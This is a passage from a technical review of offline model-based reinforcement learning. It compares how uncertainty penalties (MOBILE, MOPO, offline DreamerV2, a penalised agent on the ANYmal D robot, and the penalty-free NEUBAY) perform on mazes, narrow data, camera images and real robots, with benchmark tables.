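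Much of LEQ's progress came from changes unrelated to the form of pessimism. Park and Lee's version of MOBILE kept the original penalty but reached a total of 213.0 over all eight mazes once imagined data made up less of the critic's loss. They also tried raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.997 and lengthening the imagined trajectories that supply new starting states from 5 steps to 10. Neither change helped alone, but together they raised the total to 285.3. LEQ scored 461.8 in the same experiments, so MOBILE with all these changes reached about 60% of LEQ's score. The discount factor matters because the reward is so far away. After 500 steps, a reward keeps 0.7% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99 and 22% with 0.997.

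LEQ's agent also had access to the true rule for when an episode ends, as did most of the methods in this comparison. A real robot might not have this rule. When Park and Lee made the agent learn it from data, its total fell to 232.6.

### Narrower data

NeoRL uses the same three robots as D4RL's running and hopping tasks, but its data come from more deterministic policies and so cover fewer situations. The table shows Park and Lee's figures averaged over data from low-, medium- and high-skilled policies.

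| Robot | Copying | CQL | MOPO | MOBILE | LEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 36.5 | 52.4 | 6.2 | 52.1 | 74.7 |
| Walker | 49.9 | 59.1 | 23.2 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 49.8 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 71.8 | 54.8 |
| All nine datasets | 45.4 | 56.1 | 28.5 | 60.7 | 63.6 |

MOPO did worse than copying the recorded actions, even in the improved version that averaged 70.3 on D4RL, so a good result with varied data doesn't guarantee one with narrow data. LEQ's small lead over MOBILE comes from the hopper, but MOBILE is far ahead on the half-cheetah. If penalty placement determined the ranking, the results would probably agree more between robots, particularly as both methods apply pessimism to the target.

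### Camera images

All these agents receive a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, tested a penalty on an agent that sees only camera images. They adapted DreamerV2, which compresses images into a code and imagines future codes. Part of the code is a fixed function of what the agent has seen and done, and the rest is sampled. Seven networks predict the sampled part, and the agent trains on the reward

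r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ Σₖ(μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²,

where μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction. Lu and colleagues left out the networks' own predicted variance because it was uninformative. The weight λ was 10 for most datasets but 3 for random data.

The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over a walking robot and a running robot. DrQ+BC is a model-free method that adds a reward for copying the recorded actions.

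| Data | Offline DreamerV2 | DrQ+BC | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.2 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Mixed | 59.1 | 36.8 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 25.7 | 49.9 | 46.3 |
| Medium-expert | 27.2 | 68.5 | 52.6 |
| Expert | 7.9 | 51.5 | 79.5 |

The model-based agent learned the most from varied, low-quality data and almost nothing from expert data. Expert behaviour itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The agent scored 4.8 on this expert walking data but 59.4 on another expert walking set whose returns varied about seven times as much between episodes. Five times as much of the narrower data raised the score only to 7.1.

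Lu and colleagues found that the penalty fails on expert data. They trained a model on each walking dataset and measured its disagreement on states that a random policy had visited. The expert data contained nothing like these states, so the model trained on it should have been the most uncertain. But its disagreement averaged 0.262, compared with 0.341 for the model trained on medium data, and hardly varied from state to state. One possible reason is that the seven networks predict only part of the code, so errors in the other part don't affect the penalty.

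Lengthening rollouts from 5 steps to 15 lowered scores by an average of 15.8%, and shortening them to 2 lowered scores by 6.1%. Lu and colleagues suspect that even the penalized agent exploits the model over 15 steps. They report no run without the penalty, so their results don't show how much it helped. The later RAVL experiments on the same benchmark suggest it helped somewhat, since removing it lowered scores.

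### Real robots

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied MOPO's penalty to a real four-legged robot, ANYmal D, in *Offline Robotic World Model*. Their model takes in the last 32 observations and actions, which cover about two-thirds of a second, and passes a shared summary to five networks that each predict the next observation. The average of the five is the model's prediction, and their variance, multiplied by λ, is subtracted from the reward. Training the model on its own predictions eight steps ahead prepares it for long rollouts. The policy then trains on imagined trajectories with PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy.

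Only a narrow range of penalty weights worked well. Li and colleagues trained policies with several values of λ and then tested them on the real dynamics. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high imagined rewards, but the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, it often stood still or made only small movements. With λ at 1, policies did well both in the model and on the real dynamics. A designer who can't run such tests would have trouble finding this value, because policies trained with too low a weight also earned high imagined rewards.

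Li and colleagues also compared the agent with an unpenalised version on a simulated robot arm, a humanoid and the four-legged robot. On the arm, the unpenalised agent did well if the data covered enough situations. On the two walking robots, it overfitted to the model's errors, and the robots fell or collided. The penalised agent did better with the same model and learning algorithm, so this is unusually direct evidence that a penalty can be necessary. The results appear only as plots.

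For the hardware test, the robot collected about an hour of data (180,000 transitions) by itself while following random speed commands inside a safety boundary. The real robot was able to walk using the learned policy. Li and colleagues present this as learning without a simulator, but they report in the appendix that the real data and the penalty weren't enough for fully stable learning, and they recommend adding simulated data. The reward depends on when the robot's feet and knees touch something, and the real data has no labels for these contacts. This makes the estimated reward noisy, which a penalty on disagreement about the next observation can't fix.

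The real data came from a skilled policy and contained no falls, so the penalty kept the robot near behaviour that was already safe. Pessimism protected agents trained on wrong rewards in much the same way. A later version of the work appeared at a 2026 workshop, according to the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026).

### Training without a penalty

Ni and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in December 2025, question whether such penalties are needed at all. Their agent, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 models as a sample of what the real environment might be like, and looks for the policy with the highest average return over them:

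max over π of E_m[V(π, m)],

where V(π, m) is the policy's return in model m. The policy has a memory of everything it has seen and done in the episode. It can therefore learn to recognise, from the results of its own actions, which of the models best fits the environment it is in. Each rollout follows a single model from start to finish, since a memory of earlier results would be little use if the rules changed at every step.

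Suppose half the models predict that pressing gives a reward of 2 and the other half predict 0. An agent with a memory can press once and look at the reward. If the reward is 2, it keeps pressing and gets a return of 20. If the reward is 0, it goes back to staying and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average is 14.5, which is more than the 10 it would get by always staying, so the agent presses. If the reward is actually 0, its return is 9, which is 1 less than that of a cautious agent that never presses. If the reward had been 2, its return would have been twice the cautious agent's.

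Leaping is more dangerous because the agent can't go back. If 60% of the models predict the good state, leaping looks worth 0.6 × 18 = 10.8. The agent leaps, discovers that the other models were right, and earns nothing. Memory also doesn't reliably help when all the models make the same mistake, because the agent has never practised recovering from it.

The agent relies on long rollouts instead of a penalty to avoid overestimation. Ni and colleagues normalise the model's internal features to keep predictions from blowing up over these rollouts. The model predicts the change in the state from k features, and normalisation fixes the length of the feature vector at √k. If W holds the output weights, one step can therefore move the predicted state by at most √k‖W‖, and H steps by at most H√k‖W‖. Without normalisation, predictions on half-cheetah data blew up after about ten steps. The bound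 limits the size of a prediction but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

### Where the unpenalised agent wins and loses

On D4RL's running and hopping tasks, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, about the same as MOBILE. It scored higher than MOBILE on random data (31.9 vs. 29.7), mixed data (94.0 vs. 88.5) and medium-expert data (115.0 vs. 112.0). It scored lower on medium data (79.7 vs. 89.6), entirely because of its results on the hopper.

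Ni and colleagues ran tests on 33 datasets, which they sorted by quality and coverage. The datasets included AntMaze, NeoRL and Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot manipulates a pen, a hammer or a door.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

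It had the highest average score so far on seven datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. Its average was lower than the best model-based rival's by 3.5 points on D4RL's running and hopping tasks, 8.6 on NeoRL and 36.1 on AntMaze. Offline DreamerV2 was similarly weak on narrow data even though it had a penalty, so narrow data may be a problem for learned models in general.

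In a further experiment, Ni and colleagues tested the need for pessimism more directly by adding a penalty on disagreement to their own agent and changing nothing else. They divided the disagreement by its average on the recorded data, so the penalty weights are roughly comparable between datasets. The figures for Adroit and AntMaze leave out tasks on which the agent scored zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
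|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A light penalty made almost no difference on D4RL, and a heavy one hurt performance everywhere. But Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the agent without a penalty, which favours that version. A penalty also produced large gains on individual datasets that the averages don't show, raising the score from 24.5 to 48.2 on random hopper data and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human demonstrations of handling a pen. Each of these datasets needed a different penalty weight.

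Memory explains less of the result than the bandit example suggests. An agent without memory or penalty still averaged 75.8 on D4RL, and it did slightly better on NeoRL than the agent with memory (66.8 versus 64.7). Memory was indispensable only on AntMaze, where the agent scored 43.2 with it and 1.3 without it. Ensemble size mattered more than memory on D4RL, where reducing the ensemble from 100 models to 5 lowered the average to 65.9.

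NEUBAY also includes some restraints. It cuts rollouts short where the models disagree, and Ni and colleagues advise drawing between 50% and 95% of the training data from recorded data, which they describe as a softer way to limit trust in the model. They recommend a lower learning rate or discount factor if values start to grow too high. These measures can do part of a penalty's job, but they also need tuning, which Ni and colleagues did with trials in the real environment.

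This may be why their results differ from those of Li and colleagues, whose walking robots fell without a penalty. Li and colleagues' agent trained on 100-step rollouts in a model with only five networks that shared most of their structure, and the rollouts didn't stop when the networks disagreed. Neither experiment shows how NEUBAY would perform on a real robot, where a single failed attempt can do damage. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest putting the penalty back.
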